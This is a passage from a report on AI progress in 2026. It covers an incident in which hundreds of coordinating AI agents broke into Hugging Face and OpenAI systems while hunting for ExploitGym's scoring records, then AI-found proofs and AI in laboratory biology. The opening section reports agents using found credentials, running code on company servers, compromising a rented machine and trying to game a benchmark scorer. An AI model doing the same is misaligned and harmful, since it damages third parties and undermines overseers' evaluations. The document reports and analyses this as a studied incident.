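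METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents hoped to find records showing how ExploitGym scored their answers.

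The agents divided the work much as a large team would. One became the main coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work from the coordinator, directly or through others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing someone else's. Some agents recruited others that had little time left and had them run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. These experiments produced information that no agent working alone could have obtained. The agents also duplicated a lot of effort and sometimes came into open conflict, and METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped.

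One agent found working Hugging Face login details on 10 July. By early the next morning, the same agent had found a way to access unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's servers. Hundreds of other agents soon adopted each discovery. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board beforehand joined the attack.

Sharing of this kind makes a long chain of steps easier to complete, because no single agent has to find every step. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding the next step. A single agent has almost no chance of finding five in a row. If 700 agents search independently and share what they find, the group has a 97% chance of finding any given step and an 86% chance of finding all five. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, an individual agent's score on a cyber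 range may badly understate what a large group can do.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their execution. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they had worked out a way to produce the correct code for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the codes would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to overcome this nonexistent obstacle, and broke into another company in the process.

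The agents could not easily discover the error. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it had no simple way to tell the others what had happened. Some agents left automatic messages for the board, but by 13 July the group had not found a general way to get past the scorer it imagined. The automated alignment researchers, by contrast, got a score for each idea in about half an hour.

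Some of this ability comes from an unusual model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, and OpenAI described it to METR as highly persistent. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not question that model. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material because there was so much of it, and the agents often made mistakes.

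The incident provides evidence about only part of what replication requires. OpenAI started the agents, supplied their computing power and launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, some of which joined the board. The agents did not need to earn money or obtain their own weights. They got some outside computing power by breaking into a machine that another company's customer had rented, but they used it mainly to reach the internet more easily. They also tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, but OpenAI says it has seen no sign that any of them succeeded.

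The agents also did not last long on their own. Many of the runs stopped around the start of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, and METR could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because of these stoppages and partly because the agents had found little of use. Hugging Face cut off their remaining access the next day. The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure lasted longer. By the end of that week the agents had administrator access to one of its internal systems, and the compromise continued past 13 July, beyond the period METR examined.

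## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof with near certainty, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no easy way to find out that the codes they already had would pass. Executing an idea in mathematics means working out every step of the argument, which requires no physical work or laboratory. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the field's most famous open problems, and mathematicians credit the systems with main ideas as well as details.

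### How a computer checks a proof

A proof on paper leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and occasionally one of those steps is wrong. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, makes the author supply all of them. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, starts by multiplying together the whole numbers from 1 to n and adding 1. Any prime factor of the result must be larger than n, since dividing by a prime up to n leaves a remainder of 1. In Lean, the author must also show that the result has a prime factor, or cite that fact from Mathlib, a shared library of proved mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules. The Simons Foundation, in *From Trust to Verification* (2026), describes how this spares mathematicians much of their repeated manual checking.

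Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found. Nobody has to trust the author, so it doesn't matter if most of an AI system's attempts are nonsense.

A system that finds proofs by making many attempts needs a check that is reliable as well as cheap to run. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is a correct proof. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones will approve about 100 false proofs for every correct one. If the checker never accepts a false proof, the system can make as many attempts as its owner can pay for.

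Reliable checking also makes very long arguments possible. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results). If each had an independent 99.999% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 0.03%.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long known that the other zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. AI had already reduced that distance to 3/8, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

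*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a "toy setting" and guided the work to the right analogous situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument derives from a method that proved a related hypothesis using polynomials with zeros repeated many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Work in the toy setting led the pair to consider imitating a repeated zero with a chain of theta lifts, a construction that transfers highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion for the chain's length and thinks it will astonish other mathematicians. Maier reads him as crediting Claude with the chain itself. Either way, Claude contributed to the strategy.

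Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz, it starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so some of the starting material may have come from another company's AI. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the proof, so his account of Claude's share is a participant's impression. Without a comparison in which Claude worked alone, nobody can tell how much his guidance mattered.

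The proof's correctness does not depend on Alpöge's account. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An error was still possible if the kernel had a fault or if the formal statement meant something other than the Riemann hypothesis. To rule out a kernel fault, volunteers ran several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. To rule out a mistake in the statement, they used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted.

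### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method for that takes about n³ steps. Theorists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

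*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproved the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time. It lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain has no practical use so far. Even if each step of the old and new algorithms took equally long, the new 3SUM algorithm would need a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers to halve the work. But the result overturns the evidence that other problems were hard, which relied on those assumptions.

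An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm by adapting a 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it computes only the entries someone needs. The two authors explicitly credit Claude with the discovery. They cut unnecessary parts, added missing citations, and removed the original's reliance on random choices. They also extended the algorithm to further problems and made it readable for people outside the specialty.

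The two authors had tried similar approaches, using different matrix identities, and failed. Vassilevska Williams had suggested such an approach years earlier to her students, one of whom, Shyan Akmal, wrote up his attempts in 2023. After the discovery, she gave Akmal's notes, the 1982 paper and a paper stating some related conjectures to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Given a second prompt, each produced an algorithm that refutes the 3SUM and APSP assumptions when combined with known results, which took Fable about half an hour and Opus about 45 minutes. When she left out Akmal's notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

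She concludes that her group had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. That is probably too generous to her group, because she knew by then which old paper to attach, and finding the right matrix identity was the step they had missed. Still, the test separates ideation from execution unusually well. The public models could carry out the approach quickly when given it, but made no progress without it, even though she had still told them which paper to use and what to refute. The bottleneck for those models was the idea, which the stronger internal model found. She ran the successful version only once per model, so the result needs repeating.

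### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total weight. Theorists had an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the network's size, but it relied on random choices. Another algorithm used no random choices but was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Finding an algorithm that runs in proportional time without random choices had been a major open problem for decades.

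Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved this open problem on 23 November with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers have a strong incentive to claim ideas as their own, so a statement crediting the ideas to an AI is fairly credible.

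The ideas may still have come from people. Vassilevska Williams warns that a model may pass on hints from other people's research without attribution, so even an author can misjudge where an idea came from. She believes that Claude could solve 3SUM only because of her community's earlier work. Most human mathematicians also depend on earlier work, but this means that calling an idea the AI's credits it with putting the parts together, not necessarily with coming up with each one.

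### Can AI supply ideas?

These results contradict the general claim that AI helps with execution but not with ideas. In two of the three cases, the experts who wrote up the result credit AI with the central idea, and in the third a human and an AI system developed it together.

People had already posed all three problems, but solving them could still require new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis was posed 167 years ago, and the difficulty since then has been proving it. When a person proves an old conjecture, people generally accept that the proof contains new ideas. A sceptic can still object that a machine that searches long enough will eventually find something.

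Search alone is also a poor explanation. If an argument has 100 steps and ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible arguments, far too many to try blindly. A system has to guess which few are worth trying, and guessing well is much of what people mean by having an idea. The failed runs without Akmal's notes suggest that modest amounts of search don't replace an idea. The amount of computing the successful systems used affects how expensive their ideas were to find, but finding them still wasn't mere execution.

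Selection bias is a more serious worry. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, but the list includes only successes, and the famous problems AI has solved may be the ones that happen to suit it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. This is good evidence that the problem wasn't picked after the fact, but it doesn't show how often AI fails on problems of similar difficulty.

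There is some evidence that AI systems don't find proofs by luck alone. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about whether one matrix formula is far harder to compute than another that looks very similar. The two proofs seemed to Aaronson to use similar techniques. Two companies are unlikely to release similar proofs on the same day by chance, though their systems were trained on the same literature and may tend towards the same approaches.

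Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. This prediction depends on how definite the tests are. Anthropic's automated researchers could resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however often someone submits it. Proposals for machine-learning research looked better on paper than after about a hundred hours of work on each, and experiments in biology can be even slower and more expensive. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can have good ideas, but weaker evidence that it can recognise them where testing is slow or the score is unreliable.

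The three cases also don't test whether AI can choose a question worth asking. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a smaller choice of this kind. They generated algorithms with slightly better exponents with Claude, but left them out because they were much more complicated and they judged that readers would gain more from a simple method.

### Understanding the proofs

OpenAI's 372 results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In texts quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the AI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and said it had irrelevant citations and a bizarre new construction at its centre. The proof had a Lean certificate, so she had grounds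 to believe it, but she struggled to understand it. Aaronson, her husband, wrote that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs at that point.

OpenAI released these 372 papers in a day. If two specialists needed a month each to understand one paper, understanding all of them would take 62 person-years.

The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. According to Maier, as of 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide still relies on 13 statements it does not prove.

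On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. They also produced an edition for human readers, which is about 300,000 lines long. Making a proof short is evidently a different goal from making it readable, and Lean can certify only that both editions are correct.

Experts quickly understood some of the other results well enough to simplify them. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are (Computational Complexity blog, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Six weeks after the 3SUM result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, which gives a different algorithm that takes about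 five pages to explain. They also refuted a related assumption about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do this for more than three terms.

Aaronson argues that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many other things, some of practical value. This is a reason to care about understanding beyond the pleasure mathematicians take in it. He allows that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Human understanding would then no longer limit progress, but people would have less basis for deciding which results to build on.

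### The strain on human review

Famous theorems attract volunteers to check their proofs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, within a day of the Riemann announcement dozens of people had compiled the proof and reported that it worked. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI has arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Most results are unlikely to get that much attention. Aaronson notes that only some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates, so people must still check the rest for correctness. Even when a result has a certificate, someone has to decide whether it is worth the effort to understand.

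## AI in the science laboratory

A biologist who gets a promising idea from an AI system usually has to run a laboratory experiment to learn whether it is right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a computer can easily check a candidate answer. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and it gives researchers only part of the information they want. A failed experiment may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that one of the chemicals was too old.

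More ideas do little for such a field unless somebody can tell which ones are worth testing. AI can still help if it reads results accurately, picks better experiments or improves procedures, and robots may take over some of the physical work. The evidence is much better for some of these possibilities than for others.

### What scientists report

The broadest study of how scientists use AI is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a survey of more than 600 scientists, and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models, which each do one kind of scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein.

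Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

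Amdahl's law predicts a growing backlog if AI speeds up thinking but not testing. But the survey can't show that AI caused the shift, and the scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy AI users. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and software developers in METR's early trial were badly wrong about theirs. The findings on bottlenecks are a little more credible, because a company that sells AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

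Checking uses up part of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu, one of the report's lead authors, told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the seven hours saved is an hour and three quarters, which may be enough to check some code or a summary of a paper, but testing a prediction about what a protein does requires a laboratory and a living system. This difference probably explains much of why laboratory work has gained less from AI.

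In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists exploring a direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Scientists therefore already use AI routinely to come up with and develop ideas, although message logs don't show how many of the model's ideas turned out to be right.

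In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and the most common reason they gave was that research tasks would take less time. Saving time on those tasks would speed up discovery only in fields where they limit the pace of research.

### Reading raw results

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test called BioBasicsBench in November 2026. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew its 100 routine tasks from real experiments. A model has to interpret evidence such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacteria growing on plates, and judge whether it supports a conclusion. Earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for papers. Everyday results are messier because they include failed experiments and ambiguous images.

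According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article on AI in laboratories, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks when it could reason at length, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Models are improving quickly at this, but Astra still made mistakes that would matter. In one task, it had to use an image of DNA test results to choose a bacterial colony. It correctly saw two different patterns but mixed up what they meant and chose the wrong colony. When counting colonies in another task, it missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% too high.

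The counting error would be harmless in an experiment comparing two procedures whose results differ tenfold, but it could reverse the outcome if they differed by 10%. Picking the wrong colony is worse, since a laboratory might grow and study it for weeks before anyone noticed, yet the two mistakes count about equally in an average score.

OpenAI also warned that a higher score doesn't make a model's judgement reliable in the laboratory. It listed checking controls, the comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked, among the weaknesses. A model that overlooks a failed control may draw a confident conclusion from a meaningless result.

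### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tests how well agents decide what a laboratory should do next. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, one of the question collections in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.) It uses 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the agent received the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to commit to a next step. Each task had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory had decided.

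GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. Scores differed widely between skills, which these totals don't show.

| Skill (number of criteria) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what a measurement means (43) | 56% | 44% |
| Combining evidence (36) | 47% | 53% |
| Making the core decision (23) | 52% | 43% |
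| Designing an experiment (70) | 3% | 9% |

Astra met only about two of the 70 criteria on designing experiments, but nearly half of the others. Across the whole test, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something and 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. Reilly and colleagues took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task that pointed to evidence the agent already had but didn't give the answer. Astra then got all five right. In one of these tasks, a compound had triggered an unusually strong early signal in cells, and nothing in the records showed whether the signal caused the compound's effect or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment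 that would settle this but ranked it second. Adding the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" raised Astra's score on the task from 4 to 15 out of 20.

Astra ran each hinted task only once, but luck is unlikely to explain its results. If it had a 30% chance of getting each decision right on a second try without a hint, it would get all five right only about once in 400 attempts. A bigger problem is that whoever wrote the hints knew the answers. A scientist who can tell an agent which evidence to look at again has already done much of the judging. Some of the hints are general advice that a developer could include in every prompt, but it isn't known whether such advice would still help if nobody picked the right piece for each task.

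Gamow Labs offers to produce tasks like these for customers, so it benefits if models look weak at them but able to learn. It also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, so the low scores partly reflect how it built the test. Its announcement gives no score for human scientists. The criteria reward agreement with one laboratory's decision, which may not have been the best available. The contrast between interpreting and choosing is more informative than the 41%.

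*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has agents design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, with results drawn mostly from real data. The strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives, similar to the mistake in the drug task.

OpenAI has started to test this kind of judgement against experimental results instead of other people's choices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not yet made public, so the model can't have read them. This avoids the main objection to LabBench and TASTE, although 21 results are too few to detect small differences in forecasting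 skill.

### Improving a procedure

Models have done better where people fixed the goal and measured progress with a single number. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to improve a routine procedure that joins two harmless pieces of DNA and gets bacteria to copy the result. The researchers measured success by how many correct copies the laboratory obtained from a fixed amount of DNA.

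For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds, and scientists tested 44 in total. They counted the bacterial colonies that grew and gave the model the best results before the next round. For the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, the model proposed 13 variants in a single round, so it could not use the results to propose better ones.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure, and repeated experiments confirmed the gain. For the joining step, the model suggested adding two known proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in this kind of method. This gave a 2.6-fold improvement, which disappeared when the scientists left out either protein. The best variant of the other step gave a 36-fold improvement through a simple change in how people prepare the bacteria. Specialists usually avoid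 such handling because they consider the cells fragile.

Most of the gain therefore came from the part of the study without feedback. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could suggest useful changes, including one that accepted practice discouraged, but much weaker evidence that it learned from its experiments. The study had no comparison group of specialists with the same number of attempts, so nobody knows whether the model did better than they would have.

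The scientists had also tested each variant only once, and when they retested the eight best from the joining step, many showed smaller effects. As with the automated alignment researchers, the top scores were probably partly luck, but here a lucky result could also misdirect the search, because the model based each new round on the best performers. The winning variant came from the fifth round, and its effect held up.

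OpenAI says that the only human contribution during the rounds was to carry out the procedures and upload the data, but this was all of the physical work. People had also chosen a problem that suited the model, with a clear measure and results within a day or two, and they ran the retests that exposed the weaker variants. A 79-fold gain in copies doesn't make a research project 79 times faster. The gain is most useful to laboratories that need very large collections of DNA variants, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to compete with the simpler standard one for most purposes.

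### Robotic and cloud laboratories

In the same project, Red Queen Bio and a company called Robot on Rails built a robot to do the scientists' manual work from procedures written in plain English. A language model translates the text into actions, a vision system finds the equipment, and a planning program works out how to move. The robot carried out the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement raised the yield 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did it, but the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did.

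The robot's low yield matters little for choosing between procedures, since its results led to the same choice as the people's, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who needed the product. A robot with low yields may therefore be useful for testing ideas well before it can replace a skilled technician.

Larger automated laboratories can run more experiments. Customers operate a cloud laboratory remotely by sending instructions to its machines. DeepTech reports that OpenAI connected GPT-5 to one run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making protein without living cells. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost per unit of protein by about 40% compared with the previous best, under the conditions of the study. The scientists working by hand had tested 57 variants. Automation increased the number of tests in each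 round by a factor of hundreds, but the system still had to wait for each round to finish before learning from it.

Google has connected its own agents to laboratory robots. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, reports cycles in which agents design molecules, robots test them and the results guide the next designs. These cycles found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. Tight binding is an early step towards a medicine and gives little indication of whether a protein would work safely in a patient.

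These projects all report successes. AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark that DeepTech describes in detail, also records failures. Its team connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, where they ran 4,079 real experiments. The chemistry was simple and safe. In the main task, a model had 12 rounds to find a mixture of liquids that matched a target colour. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs on the corresponding task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs met it.

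Models did far better on simulated versions of such tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. Some of that gap must come from measurement noise and imprecise machines, which would affect any experimenter. Running a conventional optimisation program on the same machines would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

The records do show models making errors of judgement. Partway through some runs, the team secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts. Models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini had the best score for finding mixtures, but it did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different colour and correctly concluded that something in the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model,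 noticed the same kind of inconsistency and attributed it to noise.

An experienced technician would probably have stopped to check the machine. In a laboratory without people, the model has to do this using only sensor data. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for controlling laboratory robots, lists other problems that tidy tests leave out, including contamination, variation between batches of chemicals and unforeseen failures. It reports tests on four benchtop tasks with one real robot arm, and most of the other testing was in simulation.

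The range of work that robots can do is also narrow. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, finds similar limits in earlier systems. Coscientist, which ran on GPT-4, designed and carried out chemical experiments semi-autonomously, and ChemCrow planned and executed selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. According to the review, these systems are evidence that AI can close parts of the research loop on suitable equipment, but not that it can work unattended as a general scientist. The review also recommends testing separately whether the instruments worked and whether the scientific conclusion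 was correct, because a robot can carry out a badly chosen experiment without error.

Robots would therefore remove only part of what stopped the novices in the 2025 trial, many of whom had started from a wrong plan.

### How far better choices can make up for slow experiments

Even a laboratory with perfect robots would have to wait for cells to grow and respond. Reilly and colleagues therefore call the time that biological experiments take "irreducible", and each experiment uses up weeks and materials. By contrast, the colour-matching experiments took about 11 minutes of machine time each, which is one reason the benchmark could include thousands of them. Missing supplies also caused delays in OpenAI's study, where a proposal that needed an ingredient the laboratory didn't have on hand had to wait for a later round.

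Clinical trials, which test treatments on patients, are the clearest case. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents a disease from returning within two years, they must observe patients for at least two years after enrolling enough of them. Suppose a drug takes four years to reach its first trial and another six to get through trials. If AI cut that first stage to one year, the total would fall from ten years to seven, and no improvement in ideas could bring it below six.

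The usual reply is that better choices reduce how many experiments a project needs. Suppose a researcher has 64 equally likely explanations for an effect, and each experiment takes three weeks. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 32 experiments on average, or nearly two years. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, the researcher needs only six experiments, which take 18 weeks. The project is more than five times as fast, even though the cells grow no faster. A laboratory with enough machines could also test all 64 explanations at once and finish in three weeks, but it would run about ten times as many experiments.

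Unreliable experiments limit how much time choosing experiments well can save. Suppose each yes-or-no experiment gives the right answer only 80% of the time. According to information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry, each experiment then provides at most about 0.28 bits. Identifying one explanation out of 64 takes six bits, so even a perfect planner would need about 22 experiments on average, which is more than a year of work. If a better procedure raised the accuracy to 95%, the minimum would fall to about eight or nine. Improving procedures and reading results correctly can therefore save as much time as choosing experiments well.

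This argument is about what a good planner could do, and there is little evidence so far that language models plan well when experiments are slow. In *SlowLab*, Feng (2026) gave three low-cost models a simulated year in charge of four greenhouse compartments. The models chose which climate settings to try and which measurements to take while the crops grew, then recommended one setting. Across 48 sites, they did about as well as a standard grower's setting, and a conventional statistical method that started from that setting did clearly better.

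The agents ran the year as two batches, planting all the compartments together each time, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted. This was probably not the main mistake, because the measurements didn't improve any other method's results either. Applying other methods to the evidence the agents had collected also didn't produce significantly better recommendations. Feng concludes that the problem lay in where the models started and which experiments they tried. Stronger models might do better, and an agent could also call the statistical method as a tool.

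Laboratories can also run fewer experiments by screening candidates on a computer first. If one candidate in 100 works, and a prediction program approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, about one in 12 approved candidates will work. The laboratory then needs roughly 12 tests per success instead of 100, but 11 of those 12 still fail, and only real experiments can show which ones. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that programs used to screen protein designs produce false positives and can reinforce their own biases if nobody checks them.

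Such programs also need good data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs so far have come in fields that already had strong data, such as structural biology and materials science. Scientists publish their failures less often than their successes, so models are trained on a distorted record of what works. DeepTech reports that Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is using automated laboratories to collect the missing results, including failures. If this works, these experiments would reduce the number the field needs later.

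Better choices about which drugs to test could also help clinical trials. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials, companies run ten sets of trials for every success. Doubling the success rate would cut that to five and free patients, staff and money for other drugs, but each successful drug would still take six years to get through its trials.

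## What the cases share and how evaluations should measure bottlenecks

A project can fail because the plan was wrong or because someone carried out a good plan badly. The eight cases differ in how easy it was to tell which had happened, and in how many resources it took to find out whether the project had worked.

| Case | What AI supplied | What limited the outcome | Cost of testing success | Could the study tell a bad plan from bad execution? |
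|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past weapons programmes | Nothing, since they came before it | Know-how, management, secrecy | Months or years of trials | Partly, from interviews |
| Written biology tests | Answers and draft protocols | Users' judgement of the answers | Minutes to hours of marking | No, nobody carried out the plans |
| Novice laboratory trial | Plans and advice, often wrong | Wrong plans and bench skill | Days or weeks per attempt | Only after a review of the notebooks |
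| Research ideas | Ideas | Whether the ideas worked | About 100 hours per idea | Yes, people carried out both kinds of idea |
| Research at Anthropic | Code and quick experiments | Judgement, perhaps compute | Minutes to a full training run | No |
| Replication and cyber operations | Nearly all the work | Uncorrected mistakes, poor judgement | Little, in a simulated network | Partly, from logs |
| Mathematical proofs | Ideas and complete proofs | People's capacity to understand them | Almost nothing with Lean | In one case, by supplying the idea |
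| Laboratory science | Readings of results, better procedures | Slow experiments, choosing the next one | Days to years | Partly, by giving hints |

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where testing an idea takes almost no resources. It has helped working scientists less in the lab, according to Hall. When testing is easy, a system can make many attempts and keep the good ones, so poor judgement matters less. In biomedicine, each attempt takes more resources and yields less information, because the feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, as Zitnik puts it.

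The table alone can't show that ease of testing causes this pattern, because the fields where ideas are easy to test are also the ones where the work consists of text and code, and where developers can train models on graded answers. Comparisons within a field are better evidence, although the tasks still differ in other ways. GPT-5 improved a routine laboratory procedure that scientists could score within a day or two. In the test by Reilly and colleagues, which gives models no such score to work towards, much newer models met fewer than one in ten of the criteria for designing an experiment. Similarly, in AI research, agents that could score their own methods in half an hour beat human researchers' untested ideas, while most models did no better than chance at choosing between written proposals.

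The studies that best separated planning from execution held one of them fixed. The experiment on research ideas had people from the same pool carry out both human and AI proposals. Vassilevska Williams gave public models the approach they had been missing, and they finished the algorithm. Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint and left the rest of the task unchanged. None of the studies of biological misuse did anything similar, although the debate there is about whether AI helps with plans or with bench work.

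### Finding the step that failed

In the novice trial's DNA assembly task, 12 of the 60 model users who requested materials succeeded. That rate could result from either perfect plans and bench work that fails four times in five, or perfect bench work and plans that are wrong four times in five. Better planning advice would change nothing in the first case but could raise success fivefold in the second.

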